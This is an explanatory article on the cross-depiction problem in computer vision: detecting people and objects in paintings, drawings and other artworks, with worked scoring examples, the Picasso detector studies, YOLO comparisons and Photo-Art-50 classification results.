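# The cross-depiction problem: recognizing people and objects in artworks

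## What the cross-depiction problem is and how recognition is scored

The cross-depiction problem is the computer vision task of recognizing an object in any kind of picture, whether a photograph, painting, drawing, woodcut or cartoon. People do this easily. Most recognition programs have learned from photographs, and they are less accurate when the same object appears in a painting or a print.

In *The Cross-Depiction Problem*, Cai, Corradi and colleagues (2015) use trains as their example. A colour photograph shows a train in full detail. In J. M. W. Turner's painting *Rain, Steam, and Speed* (1844) the train is a vague blur, a sketch reduces it to a few lines, and a British road sign shows only a simplified silhouette. These pictures seem to have nothing in common except a recognizable train. They vary far more than photographs do when the lighting changes, which is the kind of variation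 recognition programs usually have to handle.

Image search is the first practical reason to solve the problem. A search with a photograph of the Queen of England should also return her painted portraits, and even postage stamps that carry her likeness in relief. Cai and colleagues point to the creative industries, which hold huge archives in many kinds of depiction. Similarly, a museum curator looking for every horse in a collection wants the engravings and watercolours as well as the photographs, and few catalogues record every animal in the background of a picture.

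The cross-depiction problem also matters for theory, because comparing depictions is a way to find out which attributes are necessary for recognizing an object. A program that sorts photographs can rely on any cue that works in photographs, such as the texture of fur. A line drawing of a cat has no fur texture and is still plainly a cat, so texture can be sufficient for recognition without being necessary. The necessary attributes may differ between objects, however. Hall, Cai and colleagues (2015) concede in *Cross-depiction problem* that a zebra and a horse look largely identical apart from texture.

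Hall and colleagues would rather not teach a program each style of depiction separately, since the number of possible styles has no obvious limit. They prefer to look for the abstraction that all depictions of an object share. This was a natural view in 2015, when training sets were small and consisted mostly of photographs. It is less obviously right for models trained on images from across the web, including paintings and cartoons. Such a model might do well on art because it has learned the shared abstraction or because it was trained on a lot of art, and we can't tell which from a good score alone.

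### Four ways in which pictures differ

In *Detecting People in Artwork with CNNs*, Westlake, Cai and Hall (2016) call the division between photographs and artworks a false dichotomy. They argue that photography is one style of depiction among many, and that it stands apart mainly because computer vision datasets contain so much of it. The label "artwork" is so broad that we need finer distinctions to say which artworks should be hard for a program trained on photographs. Westlake and colleagues take two of these distinctions from the art theorist John Willats.

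*Denotation* concerns the marks in a picture and what they stand for. The marks may be brush strokes, pencil lines or the fine points of tone in a photograph, and they can stand for different things. A line may represent the edge of an arm or, in a stick figure, the entire arm. Frédo Durand, a computer graphics researcher at MIT, gives another example in his talk *An Invitation to Discuss Computer Depiction*, which adapts Willats's scheme. Children of about six or seven, asked to draw a die, usually draw a rectangle that stands for the whole die rather than a single face. When the die has numbered faces, they still draw one rectangle, but with many dots in it.

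*Projection* is how a picture maps three-dimensional space onto a flat surface. A camera uses linear perspective, so distant things appear smaller. Other pictures use orthogonal projection, in which size does not shrink with distance, or inverse perspective, in which it grows. Many artists improvise, and Cubist painters often combined views of one person from several sides into a single image that no camera position could produce.

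Westlake and colleagues add *pose*, which Willats did not consider. They observe that people appear in a wider variety of poses in artworks than in photographs. A program that has learned mostly from upright, front-facing figures may therefore miss a reclining one because of its pose rather than the way it is painted.

The last of the four is *abstraction*, which Hall and colleagues describe as a summary of the object or scene. A summary omits details, and what remains often reflects what the artist knows about the object more than what is visible from one viewpoint. Children put eyes at the top of heads and draw cars with all four wheels. Beginners in life-drawing classes draw hands and feet at the size they know them to be, even where foreshortening would shrink them, and art schools train students out of this habit.

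An artwork can show one or several of these differences, each to a varying degree. A polished oil portrait differs only slightly from a photograph, mainly in its marks. The train on the road sign keeps its outline but loses all interior detail. A cubist nude may differ from a photograph in all four respects. So success on one kind of art is weak evidence of success on another. Westlake and colleagues make this point about an earlier system that matched faces in photographs to faces in artworks. The system relied on a general face detector that worked on largely photo-realistic art, but nobody had verified the detector on more abstract styles such as cubism.

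### Classification and detection

Recognition covers two tasks. *Classification* means naming what an image shows, such as whether it contains a train. *Detection* means finding each object of a class and drawing a box around it. Much of the vocabulary and the usual scoring method come from the PASCAL VOC challenge, a yearly competition that ran until 2012 on photographs from Flickr. In *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, its organizers, Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, regard detection as clearly the more demanding task because a lucky guess is much less likely.

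Classification is simple to score. One can count the percentage of images that a program names correctly, which is the accuracy. Detection needs a rule for deciding when a box is good enough, and the standard rule uses *intersection over union* (IoU). Take the box that the program predicts, B<sub>p</sub>, and the box that a human annotator drew, B<sub>gt</sub> (the "ground truth"):

IoU = area of the overlap of B<sub>p</sub> and B<sub>gt</sub> ÷ area that B<sub>p</sub> and B<sub>gt</sub> cover together

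Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 when the predicted and ground-truth boxes coincide and 0 when they do not overlap. Under the PASCAL VOC criterion, a detection is correct if its IoU exceeds 0.5.

Suppose an annotator has drawn a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high around a painted figure, an area of 20,000 pixels. A detector produces a box of the same size, but 20 pixels too far right and 40 too low. The overlap is 80 × 160 = 12,800 pixels. Together the boxes cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 12,800 = 27,200 pixels, so the IoU is 12,800 ÷ 27,200, or about 0.47, which is below the threshold, and the detection fails. If the box were still 20 pixels too far right but only 20 too low, the overlap would be 14,400 pixels, the combined area 25,600 and the IoU 0.56, which passes. A box can therefore lie mostly on the right person and still count as an error.

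### From boxes to average precision

A detector attaches a confidence to every box, and someone has to choose how confident it must be before a box counts. A low bar lets in more real objects and more mistakes. Two quantities describe the trade-off:

- *Precision* is the number of correct detections divided by the number of all detections.
- *Recall* is the number of correct detections divided by the number of objects actually present.

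*Average precision* (AP) combines precision and recall across all confidence levels. To compute it, one ranks the detections from highest to lowest confidence, calculates precision and recall after each one, and measures the area under the precision-recall curve. The table gives an example using an invented detector and a set of paintings that together contain four people.

| Rank | Confidence | What the box encloses | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
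|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | first person | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | first person again | no | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.80 | a dog | no | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.70 | second person | yes | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.60 | third person | yes | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The second box is an error because, under PASCAL VOC rules, only one detection per object can be correct. Five boxes around one person count as one correct detection and four false ones. The fourth person has no box, so recall reaches only 0.75.

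Precision in the table falls and then climbs again, which gives the curve a zigzag shape. Padilla, Passos and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparative Analysis of Object Detection Metrics with a Companion Open-Source Toolkit*, explain the usual remedy. At each level of recall one takes the highest precision found at that level or any higher one. At recall 0.50 the detector's precision was 0.50, but it later reached 0.60, so 0.60 is the figure to use. Each person found adds a step of 0.25 in recall, and the area is

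AP = 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.55

or 55%. The ranking matters as much as the boxes. If the same detector had given its three correct boxes the highest confidences, its AP would have been 0.75, the most it could reach without finding the fourth person. A detector that finds painted people but is surer of the dog loses points for that.

Researchers average AP across object classes to get *mean average precision* (mAP). A number after the letters usually gives the IoU threshold, so AP50 is AP at a threshold of 0.5. The COCO benchmark, another large collection of annotated photographs, also averages AP over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, which rewards tighter boxes.

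Scores from different studies should be compared with care. Software packages sample the curve differently. PASCAL VOC used eleven fixed levels of recall until 2009 and has used every point since, while COCO uses 101 levels. The difference is trivial for the table above, where the three methods give 0.545, 0.550 and 0.554. The make-up of the test set can affect the score far more. Everingham and colleagues warn that AP depends on how common the object is among the test images, and they propose a normalized version for comparing classes. By the same reasoning, an AP of 50% on a set of paintings full of people does not represent the same performance as it would on a set where most paintings have none.

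### The main families of method

The oldest relevant methods rely on features designed by hand. *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (Dalal and Triggs, 2005) introduced the best known of these, the *histogram of oriented gradients* (HOG), to find people in photographs. The program first measures how sharply brightness changes at each pixel, and in which direction. It divides the image into small cells and sorts the pixels in each cell into nine directions, giving more weight to pixels where brightness changes more sharply. It then groups the cells into larger blocks and rescales the values in each block to even out differences in contrast. A classifier trained on examples with and without people uses these values to decide whether a person is present. Because HOG describes an object by the directions of its edges, it suits a clear outline drawing better than a Turner painting,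 which has few edges to measure.

*Part-based models* detect pieces of an object, such as a head or a wheel, and score both their appearance and their arrangement. The most widely used, the deformable part model, lets parts shift from their expected places but lowers the score when they do. Part-based models are appealing for art because two dots and a curve make a smiling face in one arrangement and nothing in particular in another.

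*Convolutional neural networks* (CNNs) learn their features from data, in successive layers, so researchers don't have to choose features such as edges in advance. Two-stage CNN detectors, such as R-CNN, first propose regions that might contain an object and then classify each one. One-stage detectors, such as YOLO, are faster because they divide the image into a grid and predict boxes and classes together. Researchers commonly start with a network already trained to classify photographs and *fine-tune* it by continuing its training on a smaller dataset for the task at hand.

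*Vision-language models* learn from images paired with text, typically pictures from the web with their captions. A model such as CLIP can compare an image with any phrase, so a user can look for "a painting of a train" without supplying labelled examples. This is called *zero-shot* use. Chat models that accept images are also vision-language models.

### Adaptation and generalization

A *domain* is a group of images that depict their subjects in the same way, such as photographs or watercolours. Two research programmes study how to make a model trained on one domain work on another. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) defines *domain adaptation* as training on labelled images from a source domain together with images from the target domain, which are usually unlabelled. It defines *domain generalization* as training without any images from the target domain.

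Adaptation means taking a detector trained on photographs with boxes around the people and adjusting it with unlabelled watercolours before testing it on other watercolours. In generalization, the detector is given no watercolours before the test. Fine-tuning on watercolours that already have boxes is a form of adaptation with much more help, and a good result there is weak evidence of how the detector would perform on woodcuts.

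Generalization is closer to what people do when they recognize a horse in a style they have never seen. For detectors, it is also the less developed of the two. The survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) finds few benchmarks for it and little work on methods made specifically for detection. Most methods vary the style of the training images, aiming to make the detector work on unseen styles too. The definition is hard to apply to web-trained models, because calling a domain unseen requires knowing what was in the training data.

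### From Bath to web-trained models

Computer scientists were matching rough sketches to finished images by 1995. Peter Hall's group at the University of Bath contributed much to the attempt to recognize objects in any depiction. In 2011 Hall and two co-authors represented objects purely by their structure, as graphs of connected regions. In 2013 Qi Wu and Hall added simple shapes such as circles and squares to the graphs. A three-year project called "Classifying Images Regardless of Depictive Style" also began at Bath that year, funded by a British research council.

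In 2014 Wu, Hongping Cai and Hall published a new graph model and tested it on Photo-Art-50, a dataset of photographs and artworks showing 50 kinds of object. That year Shiry Ginosar and colleagues ran person detectors on Picasso's cubist paintings, and Elliot Crowley and Andrew Zisserman at Oxford searched paintings with classifiers trained on photographs. The first version of People-Art, a dataset of people depicted in 43 styles, followed in 2015, and a year later Westlake and colleagues fine-tuned a CNN detector on it.

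Around 2018, researchers began to focus on the training images. One group adapted photographic detectors to clipart, watercolours and comics, and another restyled photographs as paintings to make networks rely less on texture. OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, and chat models that accept images followed. By then, the training data routinely included artworks, but nobody had counted how many.

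## Person detectors tested on Picasso's cubist paintings

Cubist paintings are hard for person detectors because they keep many recognizable body parts but rearrange them. In *Detecting People in Cubist Art* (2014), Ginosar, Haas and colleagues used Picasso's paintings to compare four detectors with human viewers. They suspected that part-based detectors would perform better than one that treats the body as a single fixed pattern. They also reasoned that a detector resembling human vision should get worse where people do, so they measured how both declined as the figures became less lifelike.

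### The paintings and the raters

The test set has 218 Picasso paintings whose titles indicate that they show people. The set is only loosely cubist, since the paintings range from figurative portraits to figures made of distorted pieces. The three that the study names date from 1921 to 1932, years after the main cubist period.

Eighteen people drew boxes around the figures in Picasso's paintings. Sixteen were undergraduates and 17 were men. Each was paid $15 for an hour's work on 146 randomly chosen paintings, or about 25 seconds per painting. Ginosar and colleagues report that 14 or 15 people marked each painting, but if 18 people marked 146 paintings each, the average would be only about 12 people per painting.

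To turn these overlapping boxes into a ground truth, the researchers first grouped them with k-means clustering, which gathers nearby data points, so that each group should correspond to one painted figure. They then took the median position of each corner within a group, which limits the effect of one careless rater on the final box. For example, if five raters placed the left edge of a figure at 100, 102, 105, 110 and 180 pixels, the median would be 105, whereas the mean would be about 119.

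The same raters scored every painting on a five-point scale, from 1 (very lifelike figures) to 5 (not at all lifelike). The painting's level of abstraction was the average score, rounded. *Seated Woman* (1921) was rated level 1 and *Nude and Still Life* (1931) level 5.

People draw a box without attaching a confidence to it, so they have no AP. The researchers used the *F-measure* instead, which combines precision and recall:

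F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F-measure is high only if precision and recall are both high. The researchers scored each human rater against a ground truth built from the other raters' boxes, so that no one's own boxes counted in their favour. They scored each detector against a ground truth built from all the raters' boxes, using the confidence threshold that gave the highest F-measure.

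### How the four detectors work

All four detectors learned to recognize people by training on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2010. The researchers kept paintings out of the training so that the detectors would have no advantage over the human raters. Jitendra Malik, one of the researchers, had helped develop two of the detectors, Poselets and R-CNN.

The Dalal-Triggs template represents the whole person as a single pattern of edges, stored as a grid of cells with a weight for each edge direction in each cell. To score one window of an image, the program measures the edges using histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), multiplies each measurement by its weight and adds up the results. It repeats this across the image at many sizes and keeps the windows with high scores. Training sets the weights so that edges typical of people in photographs, such as the outline of a head above shoulders, raise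 the score. If an arm moves slightly, its edges stay within the same cells and still add to the score. If it moves further, its edges fall in cells weighted for other edges and add less.

**The deformable part model (DPM)** also uses HOG, but it adds movable parts. One filter, the root, covers the whole person coarsely, and smaller filters cover the parts in finer detail. The score of a possible person is

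score = R<sub>0</sub>(p<sub>0</sub>) + Σ<sub>i</sub> [R<sub>i</sub>(p<sub>i</sub>) − D<sub>i</sub>(p<sub>i</sub>)] + b

Here R<sub>0</sub>(p<sub>0</sub>) is the response of the root filter at position p<sub>0</sub>, and R<sub>i</sub>(p<sub>i</sub>) is the response of part i's filter at position p<sub>i</sub>. D<sub>i</sub>(p<sub>i</sub>) is the penalty for moving that part away from its expected place relative to the root, and b is a constant. The penalty rises roughly with the square of the distance. For every position of the root, the program places each part where its response minus its penalty is highest.

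A DPM's filter for half a face might score 0.2 at its expected position and 1.0 at a clear half-face three cells away. If the penalty for moving is 0.05 times the squared distance, the farther position still scores 0.55 after a penalty of 0.45, so the part moves there. If the half-face were six cells away, the penalty would be 1.8 and the score −0.8, so the part would stay where it was. A DPM therefore tolerates a moderate rearrangement of the body but not an arbitrary one.

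Training a DPM requires only boxes around whole people, because the program learns which parts are useful. These parts need not be anatomical, and the DPM in this study had learned pieces of faces at three different scales.

**Poselets** are parts learned with more human help. Annotators mark points such as shoulders and elbows on the bodies in training photographs, which the program uses to collect patches showing similar body configurations. It then trains a HOG filter for each kind of patch. One especially useful poselet covers half of a face seen from the front and the left shoulder. On a new image, the program uses each poselet that responds to estimate where the whole person is, then combines responses that agree into a box.

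**R-CNN** replaces HOG with features learned by a CNN. It first runs *selective search*, which groups similar areas of an image into about 2,000 regions that might contain objects. The CNN computes features for each region, a separate classifier decides whether the region shows a person, and a final step adjusts the edges of the box. R-CNN has no explicit list of parts. In 2014 it was far more accurate than the older methods on photographs.

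### People did best, and DPM came second

The human raters agreed well with one another. Their F-measures peaked near 0.9, with a small second group near 0.6, and averaged 0.83. An earlier draft by Ginosar and colleagues gives the full results:

| | Precision | Recall | F-measure | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.829 | – |
| DPM | 0.444 | 0.464 | 0.458 | 37.8% |
| Poselets | 0.311 | 0.240 | 0.271 | 17.8% |
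| R-CNN | 0.315 | 0.177 | 0.226 | 10.4% |
| Dalal-Triggs template | 0.027 | 0.486 | 0.051 | 1.9% |

The Dalal-Triggs template found almost half of the figures at its best threshold, slightly more than DPM, but only about one in 37 of its boxes was correct. All four detectors could reach a recall of up to 0.8 if one accepted enough false boxes, but only DPM kept reasonable precision as recall rose.

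DPM, though trained on photographs, kept most of its modest accuracy on the Picassos, scoring 38% AP compared with 41% on the PASCAL 2010 photographs. The Dalal-Triggs template scored under 2%. Since both methods use HOG features, DPM's movable parts plausibly explain much of the difference, though DPM also has a more elaborate training procedure.

Some individual detections show how DPM and Poselets found people in cubist paintings. In one painting with a split face, DPM detected only one of the two views of the face, which shifted its box for the whole person to one side. In *Girl Before a Mirror* (1932), a poselet trained on downward-tilted faces in profile correctly detected a painted profile. Another poselet produced a false detection in the middle of the canvas, where it matched shapes resembling a person seen from behind. The detectors were often finding parts that Picasso had left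 fairly intact, which is a more limited skill than recognizing a body whose parts are out of order.

### The decline over five levels of abstraction

Human F-measures fell as the paintings became more abstract. DPM and Poselets also declined gradually, and Ginosar and colleagues found that these two followed the human pattern most closely. R-CNN declined in a broadly similar way. The Dalal-Triggs template's performance dropped abruptly after level 1, so it worked only on the most lifelike figures. DPM's curves for levels 1 and 2 overlapped, possibly by chance, because those levels contained few paintings.

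The researchers also looked at single parts, using a method that, without human labels for the parts, picks out small patches typical of people in photographs. They examined its ten most confident matches at two levels of abstraction. All ten were correct at level 2, but only one was correct at level 5. The parts themselves had become hard to recognize, so rearrangement alone can't explain the detectors' decline.

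A few raters scored low at every level, including the most lifelike. Ginosar and colleagues conclude that these people probably misunderstood the instructions. If so, the average of 0.83 slightly understates how well people can do the task.

### Why the scores are hard to interpret

High scores are easier to get on these paintings because many are portraits in which one person takes up most of the canvas. If a figure's true box covers 60% of a painting, a box around the entire canvas has an IoU of 0.6 and counts as a correct detection. A program that always drew this box would achieve an AP of 100% on a set made up only of such portraits, without analysing any image. Ginosar and colleagues acknowledge this bias but do not report what a fixed large box would score on their 218 paintings.

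Large figures are also easier to detect for reasons unrelated to cubism. In *Poses of People in Art*, Schneider and Vollmer (2023) trained eight detectors on People-Art, the dataset of people in 43 styles. Averaged over the stricter COCO thresholds, the detectors scored between 44.5% and 50.5% AP on large figures and between 6% and 19.7% on small ones.

The comparison with photographs has a related weakness, because AP depends on how common people are in the test set. Every Picasso should contain a person, while many PASCAL photographs contain none. DPM's fall from 41% to 38% therefore probably understates how much worse it detects people in the paintings.

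Ginosar and colleagues point out that choosing each detector's best threshold after seeing the results also favours the detectors. A museum running DPM on unfamiliar paintings would have to set the threshold in advance. Even with the favourable threshold, DPM scored 0.46, far below the human score of 0.83.

The ground truth records where the raters thought the figures were, so a detector's score measures its agreement with the average rater. The raters agreed less on the most abstract paintings, and a median of scattered boxes may not fit any figure well. Some of the decline at levels 4 and 5, for both people and detectors, could therefore come from worse ground-truth boxes rather than worse detection.

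Finally, all the paintings are by Picasso, so the results may not apply to other artists. His distortions differ from those of Braque or Juan Gris, and even more from the blurring in Impressionist paintings, which the researchers suggest as a subject for another test.

### YOLO on the same paintings

A year later, Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, introduced YOLO and tested it on the Picasso set. YOLO has no explicit parts and no separate program to propose regions. A single CNN processes the whole image, scaled to 448 × 448 pixels, in four steps:

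1. It divides the image into a grid of 7 × 7 cells. The cell containing the centre of an object is responsible for detecting it.
2. Each cell predicts two boxes, which makes 98 for the image. Every box has a confidence, defined as the probability that it contains an object multiplied by its expected IoU with the true box.
3. Each cell also predicts how likely its object is to belong to each of the 20 PASCAL classes, assuming that there is an object.
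4. Multiplying the class probability by the box's confidence gives the final score, for instance for "person".

Every prediction can use features from the entire image, whereas R-CNN's classifier processes only one proposed region at a time.

Redmon and colleagues compared results for the class "person" on photographs and on two sets of artworks. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the Picasso score as a share of the score on photographs.

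| Detector | Photographs (VOC 2007), AP | Picasso, AP | People-Art, AP | Share kept on Picasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | 59.2% | 53.3% | 45% | 90% |
| DPM | 43.2% | 37.8% | 32% | 88% |
| Poselets | 36.5% | 17.8% | – | 49% |
| R-CNN | 54.2% | 10.4% | 26% | 19% |

YOLO beat DPM by more than 15 points on the Picassos, a large advance, but its best F-measure of 0.59 was still well below the human average of 0.83.

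The paper describes YOLO's accuracy as degrading less than that of the other methods. This is true of the share of its accuracy each detector kept, though YOLO kept only slightly more than DPM. In percentage points, DPM lost less than YOLO both on the Picassos (5.4 against 5.9) and on People-Art (11.2 against 14.2). YOLO was more accurate than DPM on art mostly because it was already more accurate on photographs.

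The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The older detectors' Picasso scores are identical to those of Ginosar and colleagues, which suggests that Redmon and colleagues copied them. Those detectors had trained on the 2010 photographs, while YOLO trained on the 2012 edition. YOLO's first layers had also trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs, which DPM never used. These differences make it harder to judge which design is better, but a network trained on photographs could still find most of these figures.

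Redmon and colleagues attribute the result to YOLO learning the sizes, shapes and usual positions of people. These are similar in artworks and photographs, even though the pixels differ greatly, so YOLO can still predict good bounding boxes in artworks.

This explanation fits the numbers, but it also raises the earlier problem of figures that fill the canvas. A network that tends to predict large, central figures will often be right about a Picasso portrait even if it has recognized little of the body. YOLO and DPM scored higher on the Picassos than on People-Art, which has more varied compositions, while R-CNN scored lower on the Picassos. Comparing YOLO with a fixed large box would show how much composition contributes to its score, but the paper does not include this comparison.

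### Why R-CNN did so badly

Redmon and colleagues blame R-CNN's low score partly on selective search, which is tuned for photographs. If the regions it proposes miss the painted people, the classifier can't detect them.

Later evidence counts against this. Westlake and colleagues found that the regions proposed by selective search covered 99% of the figures in the Picasso set. The regions may not have fitted tightly, since a rough match is easy to get with figures this large, but R-CNN usually had an acceptable region available and failed to rank it highly. The features or the classifier are therefore more likely causes.

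The same researchers tested Fast R-CNN, a successor that runs the CNN once over the whole image and then extracts features for every proposed region. They tried three networks of different sizes, all trained first on ImageNet, and fine-tuned each on either photographs or People-Art:

| Network in Fast R-CNN | Picasso AP, tuned on photographs | Picasso AP, tuned on art |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet (smallest) | 29% | 45% |
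| VGG1024 | 37% | 44% |
| VGG16 (largest) | 33% | 44% |

Even when tuned on photographs, the three networks scored about three times as high as the original R-CNN's 10%, and the best of them came within a point of DPM's 38%. R-CNN's score therefore understated what CNN detectors could do on cubist figures. Tuning on art added 7 to 16 points and put all three networks ahead of DPM, but still behind YOLO, which had not been trained on art.

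Westlake and colleagues treat the gain as evidence that the learning carries over to artworks outside the training set. It is weaker evidence about unseen styles, because the networks had probably been trained on similar pictures. Westlake and colleagues mention Picasso's cubism as part of the variety in People-Art. They also suggest that the smallest network scored highest because the larger ones had fitted too closely to less abstract art. A lead of one point on 218 paintings is too small to show that, and the smallest network scored lowest after tuning on photographs.

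### Do the results support part-based vision in the brain?

Human viewers can recognize objects from separate pieces but do worse when the pieces are scrambled. DPM and Poselets show a similar gradual decline. Ginosar and colleagues argue that this similarity supports an existing theory in neuroscience that the brain may also represent objects through parts.

The inference was weak even before YOLO. The human raters' decline is measured by five averages, one for each level of abstraction, and many different mechanisms could make them fall gradually. Less reliable ground truth for the more abstract paintings could lower every curve. A stricter test would compare which figures DPM and people miss, because two systems can have identical averages while failing on different paintings. The neuroscience cited in the study is also more mixed than its conclusion suggests, since recordings from face-selective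 cells in macaque monkeys point to both part-based and whole-face processing.

YOLO, a detector with no explicit parts, weakens the argument further. It kept at least as large a share of its accuracy on Picasso's figures as DPM did, so robustness on these paintings does not show whether a detector uses parts. Part-based detectors coped with cubism better than other kinds among the four methods of 2014, but YOLO provided a counterexample within a year.

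This doesn't refute part-based vision, because the filters inside a CNN may respond to things like eyes and shoulders, and later layers may combine them. Ginosar and colleagues make this point about R-CNN, so they hesitate to attribute its poor result to a lack of parts. YOLO could have learned something similar to a part-based model without anyone designing it that way. Redmon and colleagues did not break down YOLO's score by level of abstraction, so it is unknown whether its accuracy falls as gradually as people's does when the paintings get more abstract.

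The original finding now supports only the claim that a rigid template fails and that some flexible use of the body's structure helps. Westlake and colleagues found supporting evidence on People-Art using Fast R-CNN, which does not store structure as a list of parts. The detector became much less accurate after they removed its information about where features lay within a region.

### People also learn to read cubist pictures

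The four detectors were trained only on photographs, whereas the human raters had grown up with cartoons and drawings, and some had surely seen a Picasso. The raters also knew that their task was to find people.

Recognizing what modern art depicts seems to depend on this kind of familiarity. *A hole in a piece of cardboard and predictive brain*, an article about the perception of modern art, discusses a painting of a mandrill by the German artist Franz Marc. People in Hamburg couldn't recognize the animal in 1919, but a recent commentator easily describes its long snout, arms and hands. This is an anecdote, but there is also experimental evidence that familiarity matters.

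In a University of Zurich experiment published in 2010, 24 students without formal art education looked at paintings by Picasso, Braque and Gris while lying in a brain scanner. Thirty minutes earlier, half had attended a short training session on cubism that included practice in finding objects. Each painting appeared for 3.5 seconds, preceded by either its title or the word "Untitled". When the title was meaningful, the trained students reported recognizing something familiar 80% of the time and the others 60%.

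As a control, students also viewed scrambled versions of the paintings. The trained group reported nothing familiar in 96% of them, compared with 91% for the untrained group, so the training didn't just make students more willing to say they recognized something. Trained students also took longer to answer that they recognized nothing, which suggests that they had learned to keep searching. The experiment relied on the students' own reports and did not test whether they had identified the objects correctly.

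In the trained group, activity in the parahippocampal cortex, a region associated with context, rose with the number of objects recognized. A title such as "Woman Reading" may lead a viewer to expect a chair and a book, and to interpret ambiguous shapes accordingly. The 2014 detectors were not given titles. Part of the human advantage may therefore come from knowledge about pictures and scenes, which a comparison of part-based and template detectors does not address.

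Paintings can be ambiguous as well as unfamiliar. Ishai, Fairhall and Pepperell (2007), in *Perception, memory and aesthetics of indeterminate art*, studied paintings that seem full of detail but never resolve into definite objects. People took longer to recognize familiar things in them than in ordinary representational paintings. For pictures like these, a slow or uncertain answer may be appropriate, and a ground-truth box would be misleading.

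### Newer models and rearranged parts

Schneider and Vollmer list the Picasso dataset as not publicly available, which makes it harder to test newer models on it. The closest recent test uses artificial images. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) had an image generator create pictures made of 16 square pieces that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A model that recognizes only local texture cannot tell the two apart.

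The researchers tested 86 models on nine kinds of object and gave credit only when a model named both pictures in a pair correctly. Random guessing would succeed less than 2% of the time. Differences between models were very large:

| Model | Pairs with both pictures correct |
|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on images with text | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained on images without labels | 61.1% |
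| ViT-B/16, trained on labelled photographs | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50, a standard CNN trained on labelled photographs | 16.7% |
| BagNets, CNNs limited to small patches | 1.4% to 5.5% |

The best models came close to human performance. SigLIP and the ViT-B/16 trained on labelled photographs have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, about 75% and 76%, so testing them on ordinary photographs would not have revealed the difference between them. The percentages are consistent with a test of 72 pairs, with each pair worth about 1.4 points. Small gaps would mean little on a test of that size, but the gaps here are larger.

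Doshi and colleagues also examined how DINOv2 succeeds. It is a *transformer*, a network that divides an image into patches and lets each patch exchange information with others. The score fell sharply when the researchers let patches in the middle layers exchange information only with close neighbours, but barely changed when they blocked only the exchanges between close neighbours. DINOv2 therefore relies on relations between distant pieces, although nobody specified the pieces or their expected positions, as they would in a DPM.

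These results show that some current models are sensitive to the arrangement of parts, but a model could do very well on the anagrams and still fail to recognize a person in a cubist portrait. A good model must change its answer when rearranging the pieces of an anagram turns a wolf into an elephant, but it must still recognize a woman when a cubist portrait rearranges her parts.

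## Photo-Art-50: how far accuracy falls from photographs to artworks

The Picasso experiments covered one artist and one kind of object. Peter Hall's group at Bath tested recognition more broadly with Photo-Art-50, a dataset of 50 kinds of object, each shown in both photographs and art. Researchers can train a classifier on one and test it on the other. In 2015, Cai and colleagues used the dataset to compare the main classification methods of the time.

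The dataset contains 10,356 images, with 90 to 138 for each object, and about half are photographs. The objects include horses, headphones and beer mugs. To find artworks, the researchers searched for phrases such as "horse cartoon", "horse painting" and "horse child drawing". They kept only pictures where the object was reasonably large, so the test is easier than recognizing small background animals in a museum collection.

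The researchers trained each classifier on 30 images per object and tested it on the remaining images. The training images were photographs, artworks or a mixture, and every classifier was scored separately on photographs and on art. Each test was run five times with a new random choice of training images, and the standard deviation never exceeded 2 points. Random guessing would be about 2% accurate.

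### Four classifiers and their scores

A *bag of words* classifier describes an image by counting the kinds of small patch in it, much as a program might guess an article's topic from its word counts. It first measures patches all over the training images, usually with SIFT, which divides each patch into 16 cells and records the strength of edges in eight directions in each cell, giving 128 numbers per patch. K-means clustering then sorts the patches into 1,000 groups, called visual words. One word might consist of patches of fur and another of wheel spokes. The classifier learns which word counts are typical of each object and uses them to classify new images. Cai and colleagues counted the words in the whole image and again in each quarter, so their version kept a little information about layout.

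The method works only if the same part of an object produces similar patches in every image. Hall and colleagues argue that this condition fails when the images include both photographs and art.

*Fisher vectors* start from the same SIFT patches but record in more detail how those patches differ from the average patch in each of 256 groups. The deformable part model (DPM) labels an image by running a detector for every object and choosing the object with the highest score. For the CNN, the researchers computed features with a network already trained on ImageNet photographs and trained only a simple classifier on their own 30 images per object.

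| Classifier | Trained and tested on photographs | Trained and tested on art | Trained on art, tested on photographs | Trained on photographs, tested on art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (SIFT) | 84% | 74% | 64% | 44% |
| Fisher vectors | 87% | 77% | 66% | 47% |
| DPM | 88% | 83% | 78% | 68% |
| CNN features | 97% | 89% | 91% | 73% |

Accuracy fell by 40 points from photographs to art for bag of words and Fisher vectors, 24 for the CNN and 20 for DPM. The CNN was still the most accurate of the four on art. Only a graph model designed at Bath for this problem avoided a large fall.

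Some of the loss occurs because artworks are harder to classify, even for a classifier trained on art. A CNN classifier trained and tested on art got 89% of the artworks right, 8 points less than one trained and tested on photographs. The other 16 of the CNN's 24 lost points come from training on photographs and testing on art. For bag of words, 10 points come from the harder pictures and 30 from the switch.

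Accuracy falls less when a classifier is trained on art and tested on photographs. The CNN classifier trained on art scored 91% on photographs, only 6 points below the one trained on photographs. Cai and colleagues suggest that artworks are more varied, so a classifier that learns from them is less likely to fit a narrow range of appearances. The CNN also had an advantage on photographs because its features were learned from ImageNet, a large set of photographs. But bag of words had no such advantage and also lost less in this direction, 20 points compared with 30 in the other.

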